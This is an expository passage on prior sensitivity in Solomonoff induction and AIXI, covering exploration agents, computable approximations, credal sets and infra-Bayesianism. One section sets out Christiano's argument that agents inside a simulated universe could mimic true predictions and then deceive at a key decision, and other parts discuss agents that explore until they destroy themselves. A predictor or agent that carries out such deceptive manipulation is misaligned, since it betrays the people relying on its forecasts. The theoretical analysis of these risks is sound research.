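### The search for a natural machine

One objection to the dogmatic prior is that nobody would choose such a UTM, but making this precise requires a criterion for which UTMs are natural. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010. He based the probability that one universal machine simulates another on the length of the interpreter between them, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process leaves unchanged. The machines with the highest probability in such a distribution would have been natural candidates, but he proved that no such distribution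 exists.

Hutter suggested requiring the universal machine to have a short interpreter on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter consider adding the reverse requirement, but note that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. The test is also weak, because the dogmatic UTM needs an interpreter of only seven or eight bits in one direction, and one little longer than the descriptions of π and the reference machine in the other. The requirement does exclude the indifference prior for an agent with a long horizon.

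Giving the agent a library of earlier observations before it starts doesn't remove the threat either. The environment ν copies ξ until the agent first deviates, so both give the library the same probability. Reading it improves the agent's forecasts but doesn't change the odds between ν and ξ.

### Environments without traps

Restricting the agent to a smaller set of hypotheses can make the choice of prior matter less. In an ergodic environment, an agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. Hutter proved in 2005 that if every hypothesis is an ergodic environment with finitely many states and the agent's effective horizon grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal whatever the prior.

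The horizon matters because exploring such an environment to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps. Suppose it takes 1,000 steps. At step 10,000, an agent that weights step t by 1/t² has a horizon of about 190,000 steps, so exploring takes up about half a per cent of it. Eventually the loss from exploring is smaller than any expected gain from it.

The theorem fails if the horizon stays bounded. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon stays at 299 steps, and a prior can make the agent expect 1,000 steps of zero reward if it deviates from a particular policy. The punishment doesn't need to last forever, because the agent hardly values anything that comes after it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* confirms that a prior can lock such an agent into a policy even when all its hypotheses are ergodic.

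### Adding exploration

Another approach is to keep the prior and change the rule for choosing actions. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) does this for finite or compact classes of environments, using an agent that acts on favorable assumptions about what it doesn't know. For the class of all computable environments, researchers have mostly added exploration to a Bayesian agent.

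Tor Lattimore's BayesExp follows the Bayes-optimal policy until the information it expects to gain from exploring exceeds a slowly falling threshold, then explores for a whole effective horizon. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent has only a finite amount to learn, so it explores less and less often. Under conditions on how the horizon grows, the gap between its value and the optimal value, averaged over time, goes to zero for every choice of universal machine.

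The Thompson sampling agent in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. In any countable class that contains the true environment, its expected shortfall in value goes to zero. An environment that overstates the available reward loses weight once the agent acts on it. One that understates the reward, as ν does, may go unrefuted while the agent acts on it, but the agent sometimes draws a different environment. With the dogmatic prior at ε = 0.01, about one draw in 101 comes from ξ, so with a horizon of 299 steps the agent keeps to π for at least 30,000 steps on average. If it then deviates and receives any reward, it permanently rules out ν.

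Thompson sampling may still have occasional bad periods forever, so its value need not converge with probability 1. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic policy can achieve such convergence in every computable environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieved it with a randomized agent called Inq, provided that its horizon stays bounded. At each step, Inq considers plans of every length m that would teach it the most. Its chance of taking the next action in such a plan is the smaller of

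1/(m²(m+1)) and η · (expected information gain)

where η is a constant and the information gain is the KL divergence between the beliefs after the plan and before it. For the dogmatic prior, finding out whether ν is true is worth about 0.056 units of information. If one forbidden action would settle the question and η is 1, Inq explores in this way on at least one step in 18. It needs no natural UTM, because the proof works for any prior that gives every environment positive weight and has finite entropy.

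All three agents lose their advantage if the threat is real. In an environment like ν, the dogmatic AIXI is right never to deviate, while a Thompson sampler with the same prior ends up with zero reward forever. Cohen and colleagues note that their theorem about agents that destroy or incapacitate themselves applies to BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq even when some course of action would earn nearly the maximum reward forever.

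Their proof reverses the dogmatic prior. However many times the agent has tried a course of action, some computable environment fits everything it has seen and gives maximum reward forever after one more try. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually do well in every computable environment, so it keeps trying everything, including whatever destroys it. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too great. Leike and Hutter also doubt that asymptotic optimality is the right goal, since BayesExp takes actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

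Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's behavior, the more often it defers. In the long run, its performance at least matches the mentor's, and its chance of deferring goes to zero. Because Mentee explores only through the mentor, it can overcome a dogmatic prior only to the extent that the mentor deviates from π. If the mentor, like π, always presses the left button, Mentee may never learn what the right one does.

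### Recent work on universal agents

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build on versions of AIXI that treat their own actions as part of the world they predict, and add environments containing other AIXI agents to the hypotheses. The agents start from a Solomonoff prior, so their beliefs still depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. They prove that if the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, the agents settle into a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. An agent that sticks to one policy because it wrongly expects ruin if it deviates is also making the best response to its beliefs.

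*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) defines the prior relative to one fixed UTM. It also notes the common practice in sequence prediction of replacing the prior with a related distribution that agrees with it up to a constant factor. That factor is harmless in prediction, but two priors that agree up to a constant factor can make an agent act very differently. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic mixture gives any sequence of percepts that follows π about half the probability that ξ gives it.

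In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, measured by Legg and Hutter's score. They report that people often regard the choice of UTM as irrelevant in the limit, because any UTM can simulate any other with a fixed overhead, but add that it may matter in practice. The simulation argument is sound for prediction, but the dogmatic prior is a counterexample for action, even though its overhead is only about a byte.

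The suggested remedy is to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. This would make forecasts depend less on the choice of universal machine, and it would help with the agent's choices wherever the data show what happens when an agent like this one deviates. But such data can't refute the hypothesis that only this agent's own first deviation is fatal, so the weight of that hypothesis still depends on the prior produced by training.

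## Approximating Solomonoff's prior

No algorithm can compute Solomonoff's prior, so a buildable agent like AIXI has to use a substitute. A substitute that dominates the ideal prior makes, on average, only finitely many more bad forecasts than the ideal, but if the substitute gives the true hypothesis zero probability, the bad forecasts may never stop. Even a substitute that forecasts almost perfectly on average can be badly wrong at the one step where an important choice depends on its forecast.

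### Changes that keep every hypothesis

Solomonoff's prior gives a sequence the probability that a universal Turing machine (UTM) outputs it when coin flips choose the program. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) prove that the prior stays universal when another computable distribution chooses the program, if that distribution gives each finite program a positive probability and each infinite program zero probability. For any such distribution, some other UTM yields the same prior with ordinary coin flips, so reweighting programs is equivalent to changing the machine. In the simple programming language they used, a better distribution raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

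Suppose each bit of a program is 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The prior weight of a 100-bit program with as many 0s as 1s then falls from 2^(−100) to about 2^(−174). This loss of 74 bits adds about 2,550 to the upper bound on the number of forecasts that are off by more than 0.1, however long the sequence.

Some priors that keep this guarantee are not Solomonoff priors. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter's *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) compares three definitions of a universal prior: the prior of some UTM, a mixture that gives every hypothesis in the class a positive weight, and any prior in the class that dominates all the others. The first two definitions give the same set of priors, but the third gives a larger set. For example, suppose we halve the probability that a dominant prior gives to every sequence of two or more bits, and make the first bit 0 or 1 with probability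 ½ each. Every sequence keeps at least half its old probability, a loss of at most one bit, so the new prior is still dominant. But no UTM produces it, because a UTM's prior always leaves some chance that the sequence stops before the next bit, and under the new prior there is always a first bit.

Dominance also survives rough calculation if the errors shrink fast enough. A statistical model with a continuous parameter, such as the bias of a coin, makes its forecasts by averaging over all values of the parameter. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* replaces this average with a program that picks a random region of the parameter's range and keeps narrowing it. Before observation t, the program narrows the region until moving within it can change the log-probability of any outcome by at most 1/t². It then draws the outcome using the centre of the region. The errors add up to at most

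1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

so the probability that the program gives to any data, however long, is within a factor of 5.2 of the exact Bayesian value. That is 2.4 bits. If the log-probabilities were instead off by 0.001 at every step in the same direction, the factor would pass 20,000 after 10,000 steps.

If a computable model varies smoothly with its parameters and gives every outcome some minimum probability, Solomonoff's prior gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the model gives them. The fraction is fixed because the same program works for any amount of data. The paper's result puts an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's prior, but it doesn't show that any such model forecasts as well as the prior does.

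Dominance protects forecasts but not choices, since the dogmatic prior has it too.

### Growing penalties and dropped hypotheses

Grau-Moya and colleagues get a prior that a computer can sample from by keeping only programs of up to L bits and stopping each one after s steps or n symbols of output. The truncated prior rises toward Solomonoff's as these limits grow, but at any fixed limits it gives zero weight to everything beyond them. In their experiments s was 1,000 and n was 256, so a pattern that takes 1,001 steps to compute has no weight.

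Suppose a gauge shows green a million times and then turns red permanently. The program for this rule is only about 20 bits longer than the program for endless green, because it has to specify the number a million. If the limit on program length falls between the two, the truncated agent gives the red reading probability zero. When the gauge turns red, the agent can't update, because Bayes' theorem would require dividing by zero. This can happen even if the full and truncated priors differ by less than a millionth in total variation distance (TV).

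A less drastic way to make the prior computable is to penalize hypotheses for computation time as well as program length, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior does. Suppose a hypothesis loses one bit, which halves its weight, for each doubling of the time its program needs to produce the data so far. If the time grows as the square of the number of symbols, the penalty reaches 40 bits after a million symbols. It keeps growing, but slowly enough that the share of bad forecasts still goes to zero. If the time doubles with every symbol, the penalty grows by one bit per symbol, and the guarantee no longer gives a useful limit on bad forecasts.

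| Change to the prior | Bits the true hypothesis loses in a million steps | Extra forecasts off by more than 0.1, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Halving its weight | 1 | 35 |
| The program with the narrowing region | 2.4 | 82 |
| Biased bits in a 100-bit program | 74 | 2,550 |
| Time charge, time grows as the square | 40 | 1,380 |
| Time charge, time doubles with every symbol | 1,000,000 | no useful limit |
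| Dropping it | infinite | no limit |

### A sequence that defeats any computable prior

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable prior misses some computable pattern. Take any computable prior p over sequences of 0s and 1s. Begin a sequence D with 0. At each later step, calculate p's forecast and write the bit that p considers less likely, or 0 if it considers them equally likely. Each new bit then has a probability of at most ½ under p, so

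p(first n bits of D) ≤ 2^(−(n−1))

and p gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Since p is computable, so is D. A fixed rule generates the sequence, and p never does better on it than random guessing.

Solomonoff's prior does learn D. If the shortest program for D has 1,000 bits, the prior gives the entire sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1000). Each time it gives the next bit of D a probability of ½ or less, the probability of the sequence so far at least halves, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. Solomonoff's prior is therefore not computable, since every computable prior fails to learn its own D.

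In 2022 the philosopher Sven Neth used this argument to pose a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff's prior. When critics object that the prior depends on the choice of UTM, defenders reply that any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so their forecasts converge. When critics object that nobody can compute the prior, defenders reply that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these approximations need not converge. Let p and p′ be two of them, and let D′ be the sequence that defeats p′. Then p can give D′ a positive probability. If it does, p is not absolutely continuous with respect to p′, and by the law Nielsen and Stewart proved, p gives a positive probability to the two becoming completely polarized.

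The two approximations might use different UTMs, or approximate the prior for the same UTM in different ways. In either case, evidence is no longer guaranteed to remove the effect of the choice. The exact prior guarantees convergence, but nobody can use it, so anyone who needs a usable prior has to give up that guarantee.

The failure can be one-sided. Suppose one agent keeps all programs of up to 100 bits that produce each symbol within a fixed time, and another keeps programs of up to 200 bits with the same time limit. As with the narrow and broad agents who watched a coin, only the agent with the longer list considers it possible that the two will disagree forever.

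A defender could accept only approximations that are absolutely continuous with respect to one another. These approximations would converge, but each would give probability zero to the same computable sequences, whereas Solomonoff's prior was meant to assume nothing about the world beyond computability. Or the defender could say that the agent's real prior is Solomonoff's and that the approximation is only a tool for calculating with it. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. Subjective Bayesians have the easiest reply, since they never expected a prior to be free of substantive assumptions.

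How much the dilemma matters in practice depends on which sequences an approximation misses. D is unusual because producing it requires running p and contradicting it at every step. That seems unlikely to happen naturally, but a competitor with a copy of the agent's forecaster could do it deliberately. Limits on time and length also remove many ordinary hypotheses, such as the gauge that turns red.

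### Approaching the prior without knowing how close

Solomonoff's prior gives each sequence x a probability M(x). An algorithm can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) whenever one of them writes x. But the forecast that 1 comes next is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and as the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) rise, their ratio can go up or down.

Suppose that after a long search, the programs that fit the data give a total weight of 2^(−20) to the next bit being 0 and 2^(−30) to its being 1. The forecast for 0 is 0.999. Then a 15-bit program that had been running without output writes the data followed by a 1, and the forecast for 0 drops to 0.03.

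Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call a quantity limit computable if some algorithm's successive answers converge to it. One can stop such an algorithm at any time, and its latest answer will be close to the true value if it has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. For Solomonoff's prior, no algorithm can supply error bounds that shrink to zero, because one could then compute the prior to any desired accuracy by waiting until the bound was small enough.

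How one treats programs that stop also affects whether the prior can be approximated. Solomonoff's method rescales the forecasts for 0 and 1 so that they add up to 1, while keeping their ratio. Another method removes the contribution of every program whose output ends. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), Leike and Hutter report that the first version is still limit computable but the second is not.

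### Why ties are hard

Choosing an action can be harder than forecasting. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an infinite horizon, is not limit computable. Ties between actions are one reason. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, and the search's estimates of their values fluctuate around 0.5 as they converge to it. An agent that takes whichever action currently looks better may keep switching between them forever. If one action were even slightly better, the estimates would eventually settle on it, but the agent can never tell a tie from a difference too small to have shown up yet.

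An agent that accepts a small loss ε can eventually settle on an action. Suppose it changes its planned action only when another one looks better by more than ε/2. Once every estimate is within ε/8 of the true value, each change raises the true value by more than ε/4, so the agent can make only finitely many more changes. When it stops, no other action is better by more than 3ε/4. Leike and Hutter use a similar tolerance to prove that, for any ε > 0, there is a limit computable policy whose value is within ε of optimal after every history. For an exactly optimal policy, their general method needs a search that uses an oracle for whether any given program halts.

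The exact choice is hardest to find when actions are tied, but it matters least there because the actions have the same expected utility. However, ε limits only the regret expected under the agent's own mixture, so an agent at the machine's threshold can still lose 99 if there is a fault.

The other difficulty with the original definition is that environments may end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Hutter's original formula counts only rewards in histories that never end, so AIXI takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter's positive result for an infinite horizon uses a formula that counts every reward received. With the original formula, for some UTMs, no limit computation can find even a nearly optimal policy.

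No version of AIXI is computable, and the proof resembles Putnam's. If AIXI were computable, its hypotheses would include an environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. In this environment, AIXI would learn to expect a value near zero from its own policy. But the environment is deterministic and fits everything AIXI has seen, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w, and the expected value of deviating is always at least w. AIXI would eventually have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

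If an agent's mixture is computable and assigns zero probability to the environment ending, a nearly optimal policy for that mixture is computable. Truncation therefore makes it possible to run an agent, but the agent loses the hypotheses that truncation drops.

### Approximations that people have built

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published a working agent called MC-AIXI. It considers only environments in which the next observation depends on a limited stretch of recent history, rather than all computable environments. It predicts using context-tree weighting (CTW), an efficient algorithm for averaging over all environments of this kind, and plans by sampling possible futures. The agent learned to play small games, including noughts and crosses and a simplified form of poker.

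MC-AIXI keeps an exact Bayesian mixture over its own list of hypotheses, but the list leaves out any that need a longer memory than the agent has. If it remembers 24 symbols, it cannot learn that a lever pulled 100 steps ago will open a door now, unless something in those 24 symbols shows that the lever was pulled. Sampling adds another error. Suppose the warier agent, which gives a fault a probability of 0.011, decides whether to start the machine by imagining 100 starts and averaging the results. In about a third of cases, none of the 100 imagined machines is faulty, and the agent starts the real one even though its prior favors leaving it off.

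Grau-Moya and colleagues instead trained neural networks on the output of randomly chosen programs, teaching them to predict each symbol from the ones before it. They proved that a network's forecasts converge to those of the truncated prior if the data is unlimited, the network can represent that prior, and the training method finds that representation. They tested five kinds of network in three sizes, including Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time.

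CTW gives the best possible forecasts for a simpler source of sequences, so the researchers could compare the networks with the ideal there. On 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, the largest Transformer matched CTW, and the largest LSTM came close. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as any in training, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. Nobody can calculate the ideal forecasts for sequences from random programs, so the researchers used a loose upper limit on the ideal prior's loss. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. Transformers trained only on random programs also did somewhat better than chance on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

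These tests average over sequences drawn from the training distribution, so they reveal little about hypotheses with small weights. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 128 sequences each, or 64 million sequences. If a pattern comes from programs with a total weight of 2^(−40), the chance that it appeared even once is about 1 in 17,000. The network's forecasts for such a pattern depend on how it generalizes, which the convergence proof does not cover. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal in the way Solomonoff's prior is.

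*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) hypothesizes that ordinary language models also approximate Solomonoff's prior. A trained model might do so while it reads a new text, or the training process might do so, with the whole training corpus as the sequence. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on internet-scale data can be viewed as a resource-bounded form of universal compression, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) cautions that Solomonoff's convergence guarantee applies to the uncomputable ideal and does not automatically extend to Transformers.

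Genewein and colleagues report that the simplest versions of algorithms that approach AIXI directly need very rapidly growing computing power for equal gains in intelligence, and that agents based on the speed prior remain impractical.

### Seven bits in a million forecasts

Researchers train and compare these systems mostly by log-loss, which is log₂(1/q) bits when a forecaster gave probability q to the event that happened. Suppose that over a million forecasts, an approximation's total log-loss is seven bits higher than the ideal prior's. The average difference is 0.000007 bits per forecast, which is too small for any test to detect. But if all seven bits come from one forecast, the approximation gave the event that happened 1/128 of the probability that the ideal prior gave it.

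Given all the evidence, the ideal prior might put the chance of a fault in the machine at 0.10, while the approximation puts it at 0.10/128, or about 0.0008. Starting the machine then has an expected utility of −9 under the ideal forecast, but the approximate agent calculates +0.92 and starts it. This error adds only 0.56 bits to the expected log-loss under the ideal forecast, because that forecast gives a 90% chance of no fault.

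An error in the other direction may add nothing to the total score. If the ideal forecast is 0.0008 and the approximation gives 0.10, the agent leaves the machine off, so the forecast is never scored.

The limit on regret, 2R · TV, depends on the error in the forecast at the decision itself, which can be large even when the average error over all forecasts is small. A better test would score only the forecasts made just before comparable risks. In 100 starts of similar but independent machines, the expected number of faults is about ten under the ideal forecast of 0.10 and 0.08 under the approximation, so the error would soon be obvious. No such records exist for a decision that nobody has faced before.

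Even when forecasts are good on average, the errors could be concentrated at the steps that matter most. Seven bits allow for about 243 forecasts that are off by more than 0.1. If those were spread at random over a million steps, any particular step would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being among them, and a good average would still be reassuring.

### Is the universal prior malign?

Paul Christiano has argued that agents inside a simulated universe could manipulate predictions made with Solomonoff's prior, even when the prior is computed exactly. He imagines someone using the prior to predict the readings of a camera. The natural program for these readings simulates our universe and specifies where and when to find the camera. A rival program simulates some other simple universe in which life appears and spreads. The prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so the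 simulation can run for any length of time. Its inhabitants might work out that people elsewhere base decisions on the prior, and take control of whatever part of their universe the program reads as output. They could then reproduce the camera's readings exactly until an important decision, and after that write whatever served their own aims.

Whether the rival program matters depends on which program is shorter. Both have to specify a universe and a place to read from. The natural program also has to single out this camera, which may be no simpler to describe than any other place in our universe. The inhabitants of the simulation can limit their choice to sequences that someone uses for important decisions. If one sequence in a quadrillion qualifies, this shortens the rival program by about 50 bits and multiplies its odds by 10¹⁵.

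The argument is consistent with the convergence theorems. Suppose that programs of this type outweigh the natural one by 1,000 to 1 and all deviate at the same step. Until then, they make the same forecasts as the natural program, so the odds don't change. At that step, the true reading has a prior probability of about 0.001. Observing it rules out every program that deviated, and the forecasts are good from then on. The total loss is about ten bits, which is within the theorems' bound for a true hypothesis with a weight of 2^(−10). But if an agent has started a faulty machine because of that one forecast, the later forecasts don't undo the decision.

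Critics have objected that a program containing a deceiver must describe both the deceiver and its target, and so should be longer than the natural program, which describes only the target. Defenders answer that the program need not describe the deceiver, because the deceiver evolves inside the simulation, and that the natural program must also specify a universe that supports life. Critics have also pointed out that specifying a very late time to start reading the output takes many bits. But the program with the deceiver could start reading at a rare signal that the simulation's inhabitants produce, and the natural program must specify when to start reading too.

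A better objection is that if a sequence matters to many people, there is probably a simple reason, which should provide a short honest description. Christiano replies that a robot's camera is no simpler to describe than any other spot on Earth, only more important. The direction of the influence is also unclear, since some inhabitants might prefer the true reading and different groups might want different false ones. If nobody can compute the prior, the inhabitants may also conclude that nobody acts on it, and so have no motive to influence it.

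The last objection is weaker if people act on approximations, but some approximations remove the problem. If an approximation penalizes a hypothesis by one bit each time its running time doubles, a simulation that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps to produce a civilization is penalized by 100 bits, twice the number of bits it saves in the example above. The penalty also lowers the probability of any true hypothesis that is slow to compute.

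Nobody can reliably compare the lengths of the two programs, because finding the shortest program of either kind is uncomputable. The comparison also depends on the UTM. On a machine with our physics and the camera's location built in, the natural program would be very short, and the simulated civilizations would have little influence on the forecast.

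## Acting on a set of priors instead of one

An agent that can't compute or exactly specify its ideal prior may still be able to describe a set of priors that contains it. A set of probability distributions used in place of a single one is called a credal set. Acting on a credal set removes some kinds of sensitivity to the prior, but it creates new thresholds and some problems that a single prior doesn't have.

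### The range of answers

Robust Bayesians such as Berger recommend calculating an answer under every prior in a plausible class and relying on a conclusion only if it holds throughout the class. Suppose the machine's owner puts the probability of a fault at 0.005 but allows that a share ε of this prior could be wrong in any way. This is Berger and Berliner's ε-contamination class. The probability of a fault then ranges from

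(1 − ε) · 0.005 to 0.005 + 0.995ε

With ε = 0.001, the highest probability in the class is 0.006, so starting the machine is the better choice under every prior. With ε = 0.01, the probability ranges from 0.00495 to 0.01495, and the expected utility of starting falls from +0.505 to −0.495 across that range. Starting is then no longer the better choice under every prior.

One remedy is to gather more evidence. If the machine passes a single test that a faulty machine fails half the time, the probability of a fault falls to between 0.0025 and 0.0075, and starting the machine is the best choice under every prior. Another remedy is to rule out far-fetched priors. Watson and Holmes note that statisticians usually restrict the contaminations, for example to distributions with a single peak. If the owner is sure that no reasonable prior puts the probability of a fault above 0.1, every prior leads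 to the same decision for any ε up to about 0.053, ten times the previous limit.

If neither remedy is available, the owner needs a default. An owner who changes course only when the change is better under every prior will leave an idle machine off, but will keep a running machine on if each day's operation carries the same risk. The same beliefs and payoffs then lead to opposite actions, depending on whether the machine was already running.

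### Choosing for the worst prior

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for this case, now called maxmin expected utility. The agent scores each action by its lowest expected utility across the credal set and takes the action with the highest score. If the set contains only one prior, the rule is the same as maximizing expected utility.

A puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 partly motivated this approach. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single prior explains this preference, because any prior gives at least one colour in the unknown urn a chance of 50% or more. A credal set can explain it, because the agent can judge each bet by its worst case. If the share of red in the unknown urn could be anything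 from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet that pays $100 on either colour has a worst-case value of $40, compared with $50 for the known urn.

For the ε-contamination class, the worst prior puts the whole share ε on the action's worst outcome, so the score is

W(a) = (1 − ε) · EU(a) + ε · (worst payoff of a)

At p = 0.005, starting the machine scores

(1 − ε) · 0.5 + ε · (−99) = 0.5 − 99.5ε

and leaving it off scores 0. The owner therefore starts the machine only if ε is below about 0.00503. The threshold has moved from p to ε. An owner who could not say whether the chance of a fault was 0.009 or 0.011 is unlikely to know whether their margin of error is 0.0049 or 0.0051.

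Each action's worst-case score changes gradually as the credal set changes, though the chosen action can still change abruptly. If every prior in one credal set is within total variation distance d of some prior in another, and vice versa, each action's score differs between the two sets by at most R · d, where R is the range of payoffs. By the same argument that gave the 2R · TV bound for a single prior, an agent acting on the wrong set loses at most 2R · d in worst-case value.

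The agent also gives up expected gains. With ε = 0.01 it leaves the machine off, although starting it is worth +0.5 by its central estimate. A company that applied the rule to 1,000 independent machines would give up a total gain of about 500 if that estimate were right. With ε = 1, the agent ignores its central estimate and never starts the machine. This is the minimax rule that Abraham Wald proposed in 1950. Watson and Holmes object that it is extremely pessimistic in every situation, whatever the evidence.

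When there are only two actions and one has a certain payoff, the agent behaves as if it had a single, more pessimistic prior. An owner who gives a fault a prior probability of 0.005, with ε = 0.01, makes the same choice about the machine as a Bayesian whose prior probability is 0.015. Stanca therefore argues that the Bayesian approach can deal with doubt about the model. He measures robustness by how much the expected utility of the best option can change when the prior changes. By this measure, priors with heavier tails are more robust in a model of climate policy, because they already give extreme damage some weight and a small error adds relatively little.

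Another credal set, used by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, contains every distribution within a KL divergence C of the agent's own. For the machine at p = 0.005, the threshold is C = 0.0019. A distribution that gives weight to something the agent considers impossible has an infinite divergence from the agent's own, so it is never in the set. This set therefore can't restore a hypothesis the agent has dropped, while ε-contamination can restore it with a weight of up to ε.

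Unrestricted contamination does not fix a dogmatic prior. AIXI's class contains an environment that always gives reward 0, whatever the agent does, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0. The score of a policy π is then (1 − ε) · V(π, ξ), which ranks policies exactly as before. Contamination changes the owner's decision only because one of the options is safe.

### When evidence widens the range

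Learning something can make a credal set less informative. In the example of the hidden fact and the fair coin, suppose an agent's credal set gives the fact a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. A ticket pays 100 if the coin lands heads and the fact is true, or if the coin lands tails and the fact is false. Before the flip, every prior in the set gives the ticket a probability of exactly 0.5 of paying, so it is worth 50. After the agent sees the flip, that probability runs from 0.1 to 0.9 whichever way the coin lands.

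Statisticians call this dilation when every possible result widens the range. A surprise such as the machine's whistle also drives priors apart, but it isn't dilation, because silence would have brought them together.

A maxmin agent that updates each prior by Bayes' theorem can be certain to lose money. It would buy the ticket for 45 before the flip and sell it for 15 afterwards, because the worst-case value has fallen to 10. It loses 30 whichever way the coin lands. It would also pay to avoid seeing the coin before deciding whether to buy. If the ticket costs 40, buying it without seeing the coin is worth 10 to the agent, but after seeing the flip it would refuse to buy. Free information never lowers expected utility for a Bayesian with a single prior.

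The agent is also inconsistent over time. Before the flip, it prefers a plan to see the coin and then buy for 40 either way over not buying. That plan is worth 10 under every prior. After the flip, the agent abandons the plan, whatever the coin shows.

### Learning with credal sets

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, combines worst-case choice with a different way of updating. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain the method. For each prior in the set, the agent keeps a probability distribution, a scale λ and an offset b, and scores a plan by the lowest value across the set of

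λ · (expected return) + b

When an observation rules out some futures, the agent takes the return it expected from its plan in those futures and adds it to b, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would discard it.

In the ticket example, let q be the probability of the fact. Suppose that the agent planned to buy for 40 after either result and the coin lands heads. Then λ is 0.5, and the offset is what the plan would have earned after tails:

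b = 0.5 · [100(1 − q) − 40] = 30 − 50q

Buying now scores 0.5 · (100q − 40) + 30 − 50q, which is 10 for every q. Refusing scores 30 − 50q, which is −15 in the worst case, at q = 0.9. The agent therefore buys, as it planned. Rescaling the scores afterwards, as the full update requires, doesn't change their order. This method keeps the agent consistent with its plan, but it makes the agent's choice after heads depend on what it would have done after tails.

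The theory's main purpose is to let an agent learn when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that the real world is much more complex than any model could capture, while nearly all theoretical work on reinforcement learning assumes that one hypothesis is exactly right. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that keeps receiving coded messages promising a large reward if it keeps taking an action that lowers its reward until a certain step. The promises are false, but none of the agent's hypotheses includes false promises of this kind. With a suitable prior, only the hypotheses in which the next promise is true give the messages much probability, so the agent believes one promise after another and wastes a substantial share of its life.

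An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe an environment only partially. In the earlier example of a Thompson sampler with two wrong hypotheses, the left option paid with probability 0.5 and the right one with probability 0.9. The partial hypothesis "the right option pays with probability at least 0.8, and the left may do anything" is true in that example, and an agent that learns it can stop settling for the left option.

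Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, make the promise precise. A model M assigns each action a a credal set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. In each round, nature may pick any distribution in M(a), even to spite the agent. Regret over T rounds is

T · max over a [min over M(a) of expected reward] − expected total reward

For the model above, the bracketed quantity is exactly 0.8 for the right option, so low regret guarantees an average reward of at least about 0.8, but not 0.9. If several models in the class are true, the agent gets at least about as much as the most favorable one guarantees. Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm keeps the worst regret over all models in the class below a constant times T^p for some p < 1.

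Their learning algorithm depends only weakly on the initial weights. It runs an imaginary betting market with one bettor per model, and bettors gain wealth when the market's forecasts conflict with what their models allow and the outcomes prove the models right. If the true model's bettor starts with a share w of the wealth, then with probability 1 − δ the forecasts' total squared error is at most

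ln[1/(wδ)]

Halving w adds only 0.69. The agent also keeps considering any model whose accumulated error is small, no matter how little wealth that model's bettor has. It chooses actions that limit the agent's shortfall under those models, so it has no threshold like the 1/11 below which a Bayes-optimal agent never tries an option.

A forecast can be consistent with a true partial model and still overestimate the reward. If the model guarantees only that an option's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is actually 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 fits the model but is too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

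The results cover two main settings. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, had studied options with unknown credal sets, in a version where hypotheses form a geometric space with Z dimensions, and proved a regret bound that grows as Z² · √T. Appel and Kosoy reduce Z² to Z. For tasks that consist of T episodes with H steps, S states and A actions, their bound grows as

H · √(S³ · A · T)

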